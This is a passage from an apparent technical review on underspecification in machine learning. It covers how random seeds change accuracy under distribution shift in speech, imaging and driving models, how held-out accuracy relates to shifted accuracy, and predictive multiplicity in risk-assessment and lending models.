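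Six models were trained with different seeds on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading audiobooks aloud. Word error rate is the number of words a system substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. The six models' rates were within 0.04 points of each other on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. A developer who picked the model with the best held-out score would have picked the worst of the six on Common Voice.

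Some of this spread could come from Common Voice being harder, so Ginjala and colleagues also tested a harder part of LibriSpeech. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on the easy part, 4.7% on the hard part and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty therefore explains some of the increase, but the change of data source explains most of it. A version of the system with a language model four times as large had spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points over three seeds.

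#### Seeds and demographic groups

Ginjala and colleagues measured the gap between groups as the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall error rate. They used Fair-Speech, a set of 26,471 recordings labelled with the speakers' ethnicity, age, gender and other characteristics. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the error rates from the six seeds spanned 4.68 points. The usual 95% interval for a single model, which reflects only the choice of recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

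They needed something to compare the seed with, and chose a design decision that developers make deliberately: how far the projector compresses the audio. They trained the system at three compression levels with the same three seeds at each. If $y_{ij}$ is the ethnicity gap at compression level $i$ with seed $j$, they split it as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + r_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ the effect of compression, $b_j$ the effect of the seed and $r_{ij}$ what remains. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation and compression for 8.3%. Since $b_j$ is the same at every compression level, a large share for the seed means that a seed that gave a wide gap at one level tended to do so at the others.

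The result depends on which groups one compares. For gender and age, compression accounted for 87.5% and 90.8% of the variation, and the seed for less than 10%. Ginjala and colleagues chose the ethnicity gap as their main measure in advance, but planned to keep it only if the seed's standard deviation was at least 1.5 times that of compression. That rule favours results that make the seed look important.

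The probability they report for the seed effect, 0.009, also seems too low. Their significance test shuffles the seed labels within each compression level and measures how often an effect this large appears by chance. But three labels at three levels can be shuffled in only $6^3 = 216$ ways, and six of these just rename the seeds and leave the effect unchanged. The smallest probability that the test as described can give is therefore 6/216, or about 0.028. The seed effect would still pass the conventional 5% threshold, but by a smaller margin.

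Other explanations did not account for the spread. Differences in overall accuracy between seeds explained nearly all the variation in one measure of differences between accents, but 81% of the variance in the ethnicity gap remained after Ginjala and colleagues adjusted for overall accuracy. With dropout switched off, 78% of the standard deviation remained, which points to the order of the data, as in the study by Ganesh and colleagues. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged the set of accent recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, the uncertainty interval due to the choice of recordings became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed.

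#### More data

With 460 hours of recordings, changing the seed produced a larger standard deviation than changing the compression in 23 of 30 combinations of groups and measures. Ginjala and colleagues then added 500 hours of more varied recordings, and the count fell to 6 of 30. At 960 hours, the seed and compression had almost equal effects on the ethnicity gap, but accent differences on Common Voice still depended more on the seed.

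It isn't clear whether the quantity or the variety of the data made the difference. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the spread across seeds by a factor of 1.37, so more of the same kind of data didn't help. Training three times as long on the 460 hours didn't help either. An experiment with equal amounts of data suggested that variety was the cause, but six seeds were too few to settle it. If so, the result would be consistent with the two-cue classifier, where extra data matter only if they include cases in which the cues disagree.

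### How many seeds a comparison needs

Ginjala and colleagues turned the measured spread into a budget for anyone who wants to compare two systems. If two training runs of the same system have seed standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between them has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and it will exceed

$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$$

only about one time in twenty. For the ethnicity gap at 460 hours, $\sigma$ was 0.108, so two single runs have to differ by more than 0.30 before the difference means much.

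A developer who wants to detect a true difference $d$ four times out of five can use a standard formula for the number of seeds per system,

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2},$$

which reproduces the numbers in their budget. They also measured the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in that ratio takes five seeds for ethnicity and 94 for accents. Ginjala and colleagues say that the second number should be understood as more than anyone will train.

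They also warn that the five-seed budget is accurate only to an order of magnitude. With six runs and normally distributed scores, the true $\sigma$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. Because $n$ depends on $\sigma^2$, the true requirement could be anywhere from two to thirty seeds. The budget also changes with the amount of data, and at 960 hours the requirement for ethnicity dropped from five seeds to one. The study covers only fine-tuning of one family of systems in English, and neither amount of data is close to industrial scale.

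Medical imaging has the same problem with comparisons. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the seed to a statistical model of how often researchers wrongly claim that one method beats another. The squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B becomes

$$\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2-2s_As_Br}{n} + \delta_A^2+\delta_B^2,$$

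where $n$ is the number of test cases, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the methods' scores from case to case, $r$ is the correlation between those scores, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the seed standard deviations. The first part shrinks as the test grows, but the second does not. With a seed standard deviation of 0.01 for both methods, a difference must be over 0.023 to reach 95% confidence even on an unlimited test set. In their simulations, which used realistic test sizes, it had to be over 0.03.

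The value 0.01 comes from earlier retraining studies in which the standard deviation ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. Those studies had test sets of only 16 to 188 cases, so part of the spread between seeds comes from chance results on individual cases. Sanchez and colleagues accept that overall spread will probably be lower on larger test sets, but expect that spread within subgroups may remain substantial.

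### X-rays, robots and driving

Some recent replications found very little variation across seeds. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four chest X-ray models with three additional seeds each and measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.001 or less for two of the models and 0.006 for a third. The fourth, CheXWorld, had a standard deviation of 0.014, and its average AUROC over the new seeds was 0.579, compared with 0.616 for the seed in the main results. All four models had the same fine-tuning procedure, so seed sensitivity can differ a lot between models that a developer might regard as alternatives. However, a standard deviation from only three runs can be low by chance.

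A robotics experiment found a failure that retraining does not fix. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) tested controllers on PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, using orientations that were missing from training. Over five runs, an ordinary network's final angle was on average 9.6 degrees further off on unseen orientations than on familiar ones (standard deviation 4.0 degrees). A network with rotation built into its structure did not get worse on the unseen orientations.

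The ordinary network's errors on unseen orientations averaged 23.2 degrees, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 degrees. The gap between unseen and familiar orientations varied by 4.0 degrees, so the errors on familiar orientations must have varied by at least 2.4. These runs therefore differed more on familiar cases than under shift, the opposite of the ImageNet result. They were all similarly bad on the unseen orientations, which is close to structural failure. Each run also had its own randomly generated training data, so the seed was not the only thing that changed.

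In driving research, reporting only one run makes models hard to compare. *MOVER* (2026) reports three training seeds for its tests in a driving simulator, each covering 220 routes, but only one run for each configuration on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. It therefore advises against interpreting differences of a few millimetres between the planned paths of separately trained models. *PRISM* (2026) notes that papers on systems that drive directly from camera images commonly report a single figure without explaining how it was selected. Its own baseline varied considerably between two runs, especially in collision rate, so the study compares models mainly by the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

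## When held-out accuracy does predict accuracy under shift

Large studies of image classifiers support the view that, under many shifts, a model's accuracy mostly follows its held-out accuracy. When it does, a developer who raises the held-out score also improves accuracy under shift, and the choice of seed may matter less than the experiments on pixelated images and HANS sentence pairs suggest.

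### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models on image tasks. The models included many neural network designs and older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image from the most similar training images. They plotted each model's accuracy on a held-out test against its accuracy on a shifted test. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line.

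The line is straight only after a rescaling called the probit transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, then $\Phi^{-1}$ turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. With $A$ for held-out accuracy and $A'$ for shifted accuracy, the line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(A') = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the shift but not on the model. The table gives R², the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

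| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original data collection | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also a repeat | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from new cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 0.536 |
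| CIFAR-10 | The test images with independent noise on each pixel | 0.44 |

Where the linear fit between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift was tight, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the same line. Miller and colleagues recommend keeping the model with the best held-out score, but only for shifts where the line holds.

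The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a model has to detect tumours. The shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation, so the random seed can't be the whole explanation. Strongly altering the training images reduced the variation, but pretraining on ImageNet did not.

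A mismatch in pixel correlations partly explains the noise result. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pixel correlations as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

### Why the line leaves room for seed spread

Miller and colleagues analysed a simple case that shows how a tight line and large differences between equally accurate models can coexist. There are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each input is normally distributed around $y\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every one of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its rescaled accuracy is

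$$\Phi^{-1}(A) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The shift replaces $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where Δ is a direction of length one, and σ with $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(A') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is the line, and the second is the model's residual, its distance from the line. If Δ is a random direction in many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any particular θ, so the residual shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. In the 100,000 dimensions that Miller and colleagues simulated, a random direction typically has a component of about 0.003 along a model's weights.

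If the models instead differ along the direction of the shift, their accuracy under shift can be far from what the linear fit to held-out accuracy predicts. Miller and colleagues note that someone who knows the models can choose a shift that breaks this linear relationship. D'Amour and colleagues did this for the network with random features by choosing a shift in the direction of one model's error.

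Two models with equal held-out accuracy have the same predicted accuracy under shift, so any difference between their actual accuracies under shift is a difference in residuals. Underspecification concerns these residuals, which can be large enough to matter in practice even when R² is high. R² measures them relative to the spread of accuracies across the whole collection of models, which is wide when the collection includes both poor and excellent models.

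For the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports fitted values of $a=0.768$ and $b=-0.287$. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.03 on the rescaled axis, and a collection of models covers held-out accuracies from 60% to 95% evenly on that axis, R² is about 0.99. Now suppose a developer trains 50 models at each of three levels of held-out accuracy, and the models' residuals follow a normal distribution.

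| Held-out accuracy of all 50 | Shifted accuracy on the line | Likely worst of 50 | Likely best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.3% | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| 80% | 64.0% | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| 95% | 83.6% | 81.8% | 85.2% |

Held-out accuracy predicts very well which row a model belongs to, but it doesn't predict the differences within a row. In the last row, the best and worst models are more than three points apart. For mild shifts such as ImageNet-V2, Miller and colleagues conjecture that ordinary models lie within one point of the line, which would limit the difference under shift between two models with equal held-out accuracy to two points.

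Jordan found the same contrast in real networks. He trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, 1,000 times on ImageNet. Across those runs, ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy, compared with 99.6% across the 219 models in Miller and colleagues' study.

### How much of the spread is real

Part of that contrast comes from noise in the test scores. Jordan's coin-flip formula gives the variance that a finite test set would produce if every run made its errors independently. He estimates the variance in true accuracy by subtracting this from the variance he observes:

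$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(1-e_i)\right).$$

For the 1,000 ImageNet networks, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.118 points, but the estimate for true accuracy was only 0.034.

Jordan traces the noise to a property called class-wise calibration. If 30% of runs label an image "cat", the image really is a cat about 30% of the time. Take a task with two classes and a case that a fraction $q$ of runs label positive. Under calibration the case is positive with probability $q$, so a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$. The variance of a single run's error on that case is $q(1-q)$, which is half as much. The variance of a test score on $n$ cases is therefore about

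$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}.$$

A pipeline with a 5% error rate on 10,000 test cases would show a spread in accuracy of 0.16 percentage points across random seeds even if all its models were equally good. The formula behind this estimate closely matched the measured spreads on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

This is strong evidence against reading much into small differences in held-out score, but it does not carry over to shifted data. The size of the seed effect on one shift is also a poor guide to its size on another. Jordan estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy at 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2, but 0.179 on ObjectNet (photographs of objects in unusual positions), 0.181 on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). On the drawings, the best and worst of 50 runs would be a little over one point apart. D'Amour and colleagues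 measured a much larger standard deviation, 2.4 points, for ResNet-50 on pixelated images, though the networks differed as well as the shifts.

Models with equal accuracy can also get different cases wrong. Pairs of Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds gave different answers on an average of 5.19% of the test images. The finding doesn't cover other properties of a model. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* repeats his split-half check on formal robustness proofs for ten networks that read handwritten digits. The number of successful proofs on one half of the images correlated at 0.96 or more with the number on the other half, so the large differences between those seeds weren't noise from the choice of images. The correlation was much weaker on a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars.

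### Agreement on the line

Calibration also implies that the probability of two runs disagreeing about a case, $2q(1-q)$, equals the probability that a given run is wrong. The rate at which two networks disagree therefore estimates their error rate without labels. This is useful for data from a new hospital or camera, where images are easy to collect but labels are often expensive.

Calibration often fails under shift, and the raw estimate can then be far off. Baek and colleagues found that it missed the true accuracy on the FMoW satellite images by 9 points on average. Their method doesn't need calibration. They measured how often pairs of networks give the same answer on held-out data and on shifted data, and plotted the two rates on probit axes. When the networks' held-out and shifted accuracies lie on a line, their agreement rates do too, with almost the same slope and intercept. A developer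 can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's shifted accuracy from its held-out accuracy. On FMoW this reduced the average error to 1.4 points, and a refinement reduced it to 1.3.

The agreement line and the accuracy line don't always match. For CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. For a model with 95% held-out accuracy, it predicts 87.6% accuracy under shift, while the accuracy line predicts 83.6%. Errors of about four points were typical on that dataset, even though both lines fitted almost perfectly.

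Baek and colleagues also report that the slopes and intercepts match only for neural networks, so the method does not apply to random forests or nearest neighbours. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement lies close to a line, and the refined method's errors were about five percentage points. A developer can detect this problem in advance, without any labels, by checking how closely the agreement rates fit a line.

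The basic method also can't help choose between models from an underspecified pipeline when they have the same held-out accuracy, since it gives them the same estimate. The refined version can separate them because it also uses each model's agreement with the others on the shifted data. But it favours models that agree with the majority, and the majority may share a fault. The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues scored 1% on average on the passive sentences, so pairs of them must have agreed, on average, on at least about 98% of those sentences, nearly always on the wrong answer.

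*ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting accuracy under shift, found that current methods fail when the groups in the data have strong spurious correlations, meaning links between a cue and a label that do not hold in general. In a test on groups without such links, raw agreement ranked performance fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.68 to 0.92.

### When higher held-out accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy

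Both lines slope upwards, but in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where models with higher held-out accuracy had lower accuracy under shift. The cause is the kind of structural failure shown by the surgical ink example.

Their theoretical analysis uses a linear model, and a small case of that type can be worked out by hand. Let $y = x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ is a reliable feature and ε is noise with variance 1. A second feature is $s = y + \alpha\eta$, where η is also noise with variance 1 and α changes between training and use. With $\alpha=0.5$ in training, the best prediction from both features is $x + 0.8(s-x)$, and its expected squared error is

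$$0.04 + 0.64\,\alpha^2.$$

On held-out data the two-feature model has an error of 0.2, against 1 for a model that uses $x$ alone. If α rises to 2 in use, the two-feature model's error becomes 2.6, while the other model's stays at 1. The model that uses $x$ alone is safer, but its held-out error is so much higher that it would fall outside the near-optimal set under any reasonable tolerance.

For the main experiment, Teney and colleagues took ten networks that Camelyon17's creators had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten epochs, which produced 1,000 models. For nearly all ten networks, longer retraining came with slightly higher held-out accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital. They then trained more models with an added penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These models covered a wider range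 of accuracies, and as held-out accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the trade-off between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift because of how they chose models. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues, for example, reported no trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only their ordinary models with ten epochs of retraining and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trend vanished and the points formed a vertical band. Experiments that discard every model with a lower held-out score will also miss the trade-off.

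The evidence for the effect is uneven. Among the ordinary Camelyon17 models, held-out accuracy varied so little that the trend is sometimes visible only in enlarged plots, and the clearer pattern depends on a training method that most developers wouldn't use. But Teney and colleagues also found inverse relationships, to differing degrees, on four of five other datasets with standard training methods. On two of them, the epoch with the best held-out score clearly differed from the epoch with the best score under shift. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are.

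### Scale and pretraining

Pretraining can raise accuracy without changing the relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift. Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuning ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 or FMoW improved both accuracies, but the models stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch. On iWildCam, the pretrained models followed a different line.

Pretraining may reduce the variation between seeds. Jordan cites Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found in an analysis of logistic regression that behaviour on inputs outside the range of the training data depends more on the starting weights without pretraining. In the two-cue classifier, the starting weights determined this behaviour completely. The pretraining seed still matters, as it did for BERT. Retraining the last layer of the Camelyon17 networks with new seeds made little difference, but the ten original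 networks differed considerably at the new hospital.

The evidence on model size is mixed. The larger of Jordan's two BERT models varied more than the smaller, but this was on an ordinary test and probably reflects unstable fine-tuning. In the speech experiments of Ginjala and colleagues, the larger system's error rates on Common Voice covered a much narrower range than the smaller system's. But the larger system had only three seeds and the smaller had six, and more runs tend to produce a wider range even when the underlying spread is equal. Correcting for this, assuming a normal distribution, gives standard deviations of about 3.4 points for the smaller system and 1.6 for the larger. The larger system may well be more stable, but three runs are too few to rule out equal stability.

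Teney and colleagues doubt that scale alone would remove inverse relationships, because more examples from a biased distribution have the same bias. They cite research that attributes the robustness of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to the kind of data it learned from rather than the amount.

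## Predictive multiplicity: equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases

Equally accurate models can contradict each other even without distribution shift, because two models with the same number of errors on a held-out test can make them on different people. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that this is possible in principle whenever a model makes any errors.

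### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues measure conflicts against a baseline $f_0$, the classifier that the developer would normally deploy. Write $S_\varepsilon$ for their near-optimal set, which allows an error rate up to ε above the baseline's on the $n$ training cases. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one classifier in the set contradicts the baseline:

$$\alpha_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{f\in S_\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)],$$

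where the bracket equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they don't. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single classifier contradicts the baseline:

$$\delta_\varepsilon = \max_{f\in S_\varepsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)].$$

The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. Ambiguity can use a different rival model for each person, whereas for discrepancy all the conflicts counted must come from the same rival.

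Suppose three models each get eight of ten cases right.

| Case | Baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 and 4 | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | right | right | wrong |
| 6 to 10 | right | right | right |

If the only possible answers are yes and no, two models disagree on a case exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Model A disagrees with the baseline on cases 1 to 4, and model B disagrees with it on cases 2 and 5. Discrepancy is therefore 40% and ambiguity is 50%.

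The same reasoning gives an upper limit on discrepancy. Every conflict uses up an error by one of the two models, so there can't be more conflicts than the two models have errors between them. If $\hat R(f_0)$ is the baseline's error rate, a rival's is at most $\hat R(f_0)+\varepsilon$, and so

$$\delta_\varepsilon \le 2\hat R(f_0)+\varepsilon.$$

In the example, the limit on discrepancy is 40%, which model A reaches. Adding three more models, one wrong on cases 6 and 7, one on cases 8 and 9, and one on cases 9 and 10, would raise ambiguity to 100% and leave discrepancy at 40%.

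Ambiguity also gives the same weight to a person whom one model in a thousand treats differently and a person on whom the models split evenly. Self-consistency distinguishes the two. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) defines it for a pool of $K$ models as the share of pairs that agree about a case. Apicella and colleagues use the share of pairs that disagree. If $r$ of the models are wrong about the case, $r(K-r)$ pairs disagree. In the example, only one of the three pairs agrees on each of cases 1 to 5, so self-consistency averaged over all the cases is 67%.

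Singh and Castillo prove a lower bound on this average. Let $\mu$ be the average number of models that are wrong about a case, which is $K$ times their average error rate, and let $u$ be the fractional part of $\mu$. Then average self-consistency is at least

$$1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)-u(1-u)}{K(K-1)/2}.$$

For the ten cases, $\mu$ is 0.6 and the bound is 60%. The models would reach the bound if their errors were spread as evenly as possible, for instance if model B were wrong on cases 5 and 6. They stay below it because the baseline and model B are both wrong on case 1.

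### Searching the near-optimal set

Ambiguity and discrepancy depend on every model in the set, and developers can rarely list all the models. For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues calculate both measures exactly by mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are 0 or 1 and record things like whether the classifier gets a case right. To find ambiguity, they look for the most accurate linear classifier that contradicts the baseline on each case. If that classifier is within the tolerance, the case counts as ambiguous. To find discrepancy, they look for the classifier within the tolerance that agrees with the baseline least often.

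This is slow and works only for linear classifiers. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) replaces the exact count of agreements with a smoother quantity that ordinary optimisers can handle. Its search is up to 10,000 times faster and extends to some non-linear classifiers, but it no longer guarantees the exact answer. Sparse decision trees, which have few branches, can be enumerated completely because there are finitely many candidates. Singh and Castillo cite a 2022 method by Xin and colleagues that does this.

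Retraining, the usual way to sample a neural network's near-optimal set, can only understate ambiguity and discrepancy. Both are maxima over the set, so including the models the sample missed could raise them but not lower them. Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on a dataset where the exact figures were 44% and 17%. Self-consistency is an average, so a sample can overstate or understate it.

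Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that a simple pool of retrained models can be enough for a provider's evaluation. Such a pool may be enough to find people whose predictions are unstable, especially if the provider varies more than one setting, but it can't show that a person's prediction is stable. Apicella and colleagues found that ambiguity stopped rising much once the tolerance was moderate. This plateau isn't good evidence that a pool has captured all the conflicts, because a fixed pool of networks can stop producing new ones before the full set of near-optimal models does.

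An exact search shows whether any defensible model would have treated a person differently, while a retraining experiment tests whether the developer's own procedure might have produced such a model. Singh and Castillo call these existential and procedural multiplicity. An auditor may not know the best achievable model, so *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set of competing models relative to any reference model with satisfactory performance on test data. A weak reference model lets more competing models into the set.

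### Two studies of reoffending

Predicting whether someone will commit another crime is a natural test of predictive multiplicity, because even good models are often wrong. In 2019 Marx and colleagues applied their exact search to eight datasets drawn from American criminal justice records. The best linear classifiers misclassified 31% to 38% of the training cases, depending on the dataset. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets.

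The 44% and 17% figures come from a dataset on rearrest that the news organisation ProPublica published in its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool. The baseline predicted that one person would be rearrested, while a rival with the same training error (32.7%) and test error (33.4%) predicted that the person would not. The bound would have allowed a discrepancy of 66%, so the models made many of the same errors. For violent rearrest, 72.9% of African-Americans had an ambiguous prediction, compared with 37.2% of white people. Choosing the fairest near-optimal model did not single out one model either, because 102 models were within one point of the best on fairness.

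Singh and Castillo revisited the problem with data from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each risk factor, and required that a worse indicator never lower the score. They also searched for models with small differences in error rates between groups. This gave 78 models within one point of the best they found. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models agreed 91% of the time on average. The lower bound on this average is 54% for a pool of that size with an average error of 35%, which is about the error of their basic scoring systems on this test. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models weighted the risk factors very differently, but they mostly made errors on the same people.

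Singh and Castillo conclude that having many equally accurate models need not mean severe predictive multiplicity. But the difference from the 2019 results is smaller than it looks. If all 78 models agreed about 70% of people, the other 30% had ambiguous predictions, which is well within the range reported in 2019. The 91% figure looks more reassuring because it averages over pairs of models. It also describes a limited pool, and Singh and Castillo leave open whether another near-optimal model could reverse a given person's prediction. The models in the two studies also predict different outcomes, rearrest in most of the American datasets and a return to prison in Catalonia.

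They suggest that their extra requirements may have helped by ruling out many models. Requirements can also have the opposite effect. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) constructs a case in which a fairness constraint leaves two equally good classifiers that decide differently. Although a constraint can only remove models, it may remove the most accurate one and leave several tied for the best remaining score.

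### The same answer with a different risk

Many systems report a probability instead of a yes or no, and for these, counting reversed decisions misses part of the disagreement between models. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, show two models that give the same yes-or-no answer to each of 400 artificial cases. One case has a risk of 9.3% under the first model and 40.0% under the second. Both risks are below a 50% threshold, but a lender who refuses anyone above 20% would accept this person under the first model and refuse them under the second. The two models perform almost equally well overall, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89.

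They define a person's viable prediction range as the interval from the lowest to the highest risk that any near-optimal model assigns. To estimate it, they fit the best logistic regression that gives the person a risk of at least, say, 40%, check whether it is within the tolerance, and repeat this for other values. Ambiguity becomes the share of people whose risk can change by at least a chosen amount, and discrepancy the largest share whose risk changes that much under a single replacement model. The table gives results for a tolerance of 1% and a change of 20 percentage points.

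| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS data) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For almost every apnoea patient, some near-optimal model would change the estimated risk by at least 20 points. But no single near-optimal model would change the estimates of more than 1.2% of patients by that much, so a hospital that replaced its model with another near-optimal one would see few changes this large.

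### Which cases attract conflict

Models are most likely to disagree about cases near the decision boundary, since a small change in the model can move these cases across it. In Catalonia, disagreement was mostly confined to people with scores close to the threshold. In the breast cancer data, every patient with a baseline risk between 45% and 55% was ambiguous under one of the tolerances that Watson-Daniels and colleagues used.

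Unusual cases are also exposed to conflicting predictions, because few similar examples constrain the models. Across the datasets studied, fewer than 10% of cases with more than 20 exact duplicates were ambiguous. Models mostly agreed on outliers far from the decision boundary. Making two artificial classes overlap more raised ambiguity from 1% to 21%. In another artificial dataset, ambiguity was much higher for a small group whose features followed a different pattern from the majority's. In the COMPAS data, ambiguity in risk scores was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African-Americans. The order of the last two groups is the reverse of the 2019 result on violent rearrest, so which group is most exposed to conflicting predictions depends on the outcome and the measure.

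Ali and colleagues use disagreement between models to separate errors caused by noise in the outcome, which no model could predict, from errors caused by not knowing which model is best. They argue that if the models are flexible enough, errors on cases where all near-optimal models agree must come from noise. In their example, two classifiers are each 80% accurate but disagree on 29% of cases.

The flexibility assumption matters a lot. The four linear classifiers in the earlier 100-case example disagree about every case, even though the outcome contains no noise and a more flexible classifier would make no errors. Flexible models can also make the same error for reasons other than noise, as the BERT models did on passive sentences.

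### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a philosophical argument that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself, unless the person has some other right that makes the arbitrariness matter. The bank has a reason to use an accurate model, but it is hard to see why it would owe applicants a particular one. Switching would also hurt someone else. In the ten-case example, replacing the baseline with model A corrects the errors on cases 1 and 2 but creates new ones on cases 3 and 4.

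The usual reply is that the bank may struggle to explain why it needed the model that refused this applicant, as *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) notes. This matters more if the decision-maker owes the person an explanation, which is clearer for a court than for a private lender. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes cases by whether people have alternatives. Someone rejected by one employer can apply to another, but people usually have no equivalent second chance in law or medicine.

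That distinction weakens if every employer buys the same model, because the same people are then rejected everywhere. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a single arbitrary rejection can still object to the same people being rejected repeatedly, and making all models agree would make that problem worse.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that a model's prediction about someone is unreliable if equally accurate models disagree about that person. They recommend that providers measure this disagreement for each person and report it to the organisations that use the system. Their legal argument is an interpretation of the Act's text, and they had no case law to draw on. Their proposal is easier to defend than the claim that arbitrariness is a wrong, because a doctor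 or parole board can use the information whatever they think about fairness.

Disagreement between models affects people only if decision-makers follow the scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on whether they do. It describes a field experiment in college admissions that randomly assigns which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees, to isolate the model's effect on the outcome.

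### Resolving the conflicts

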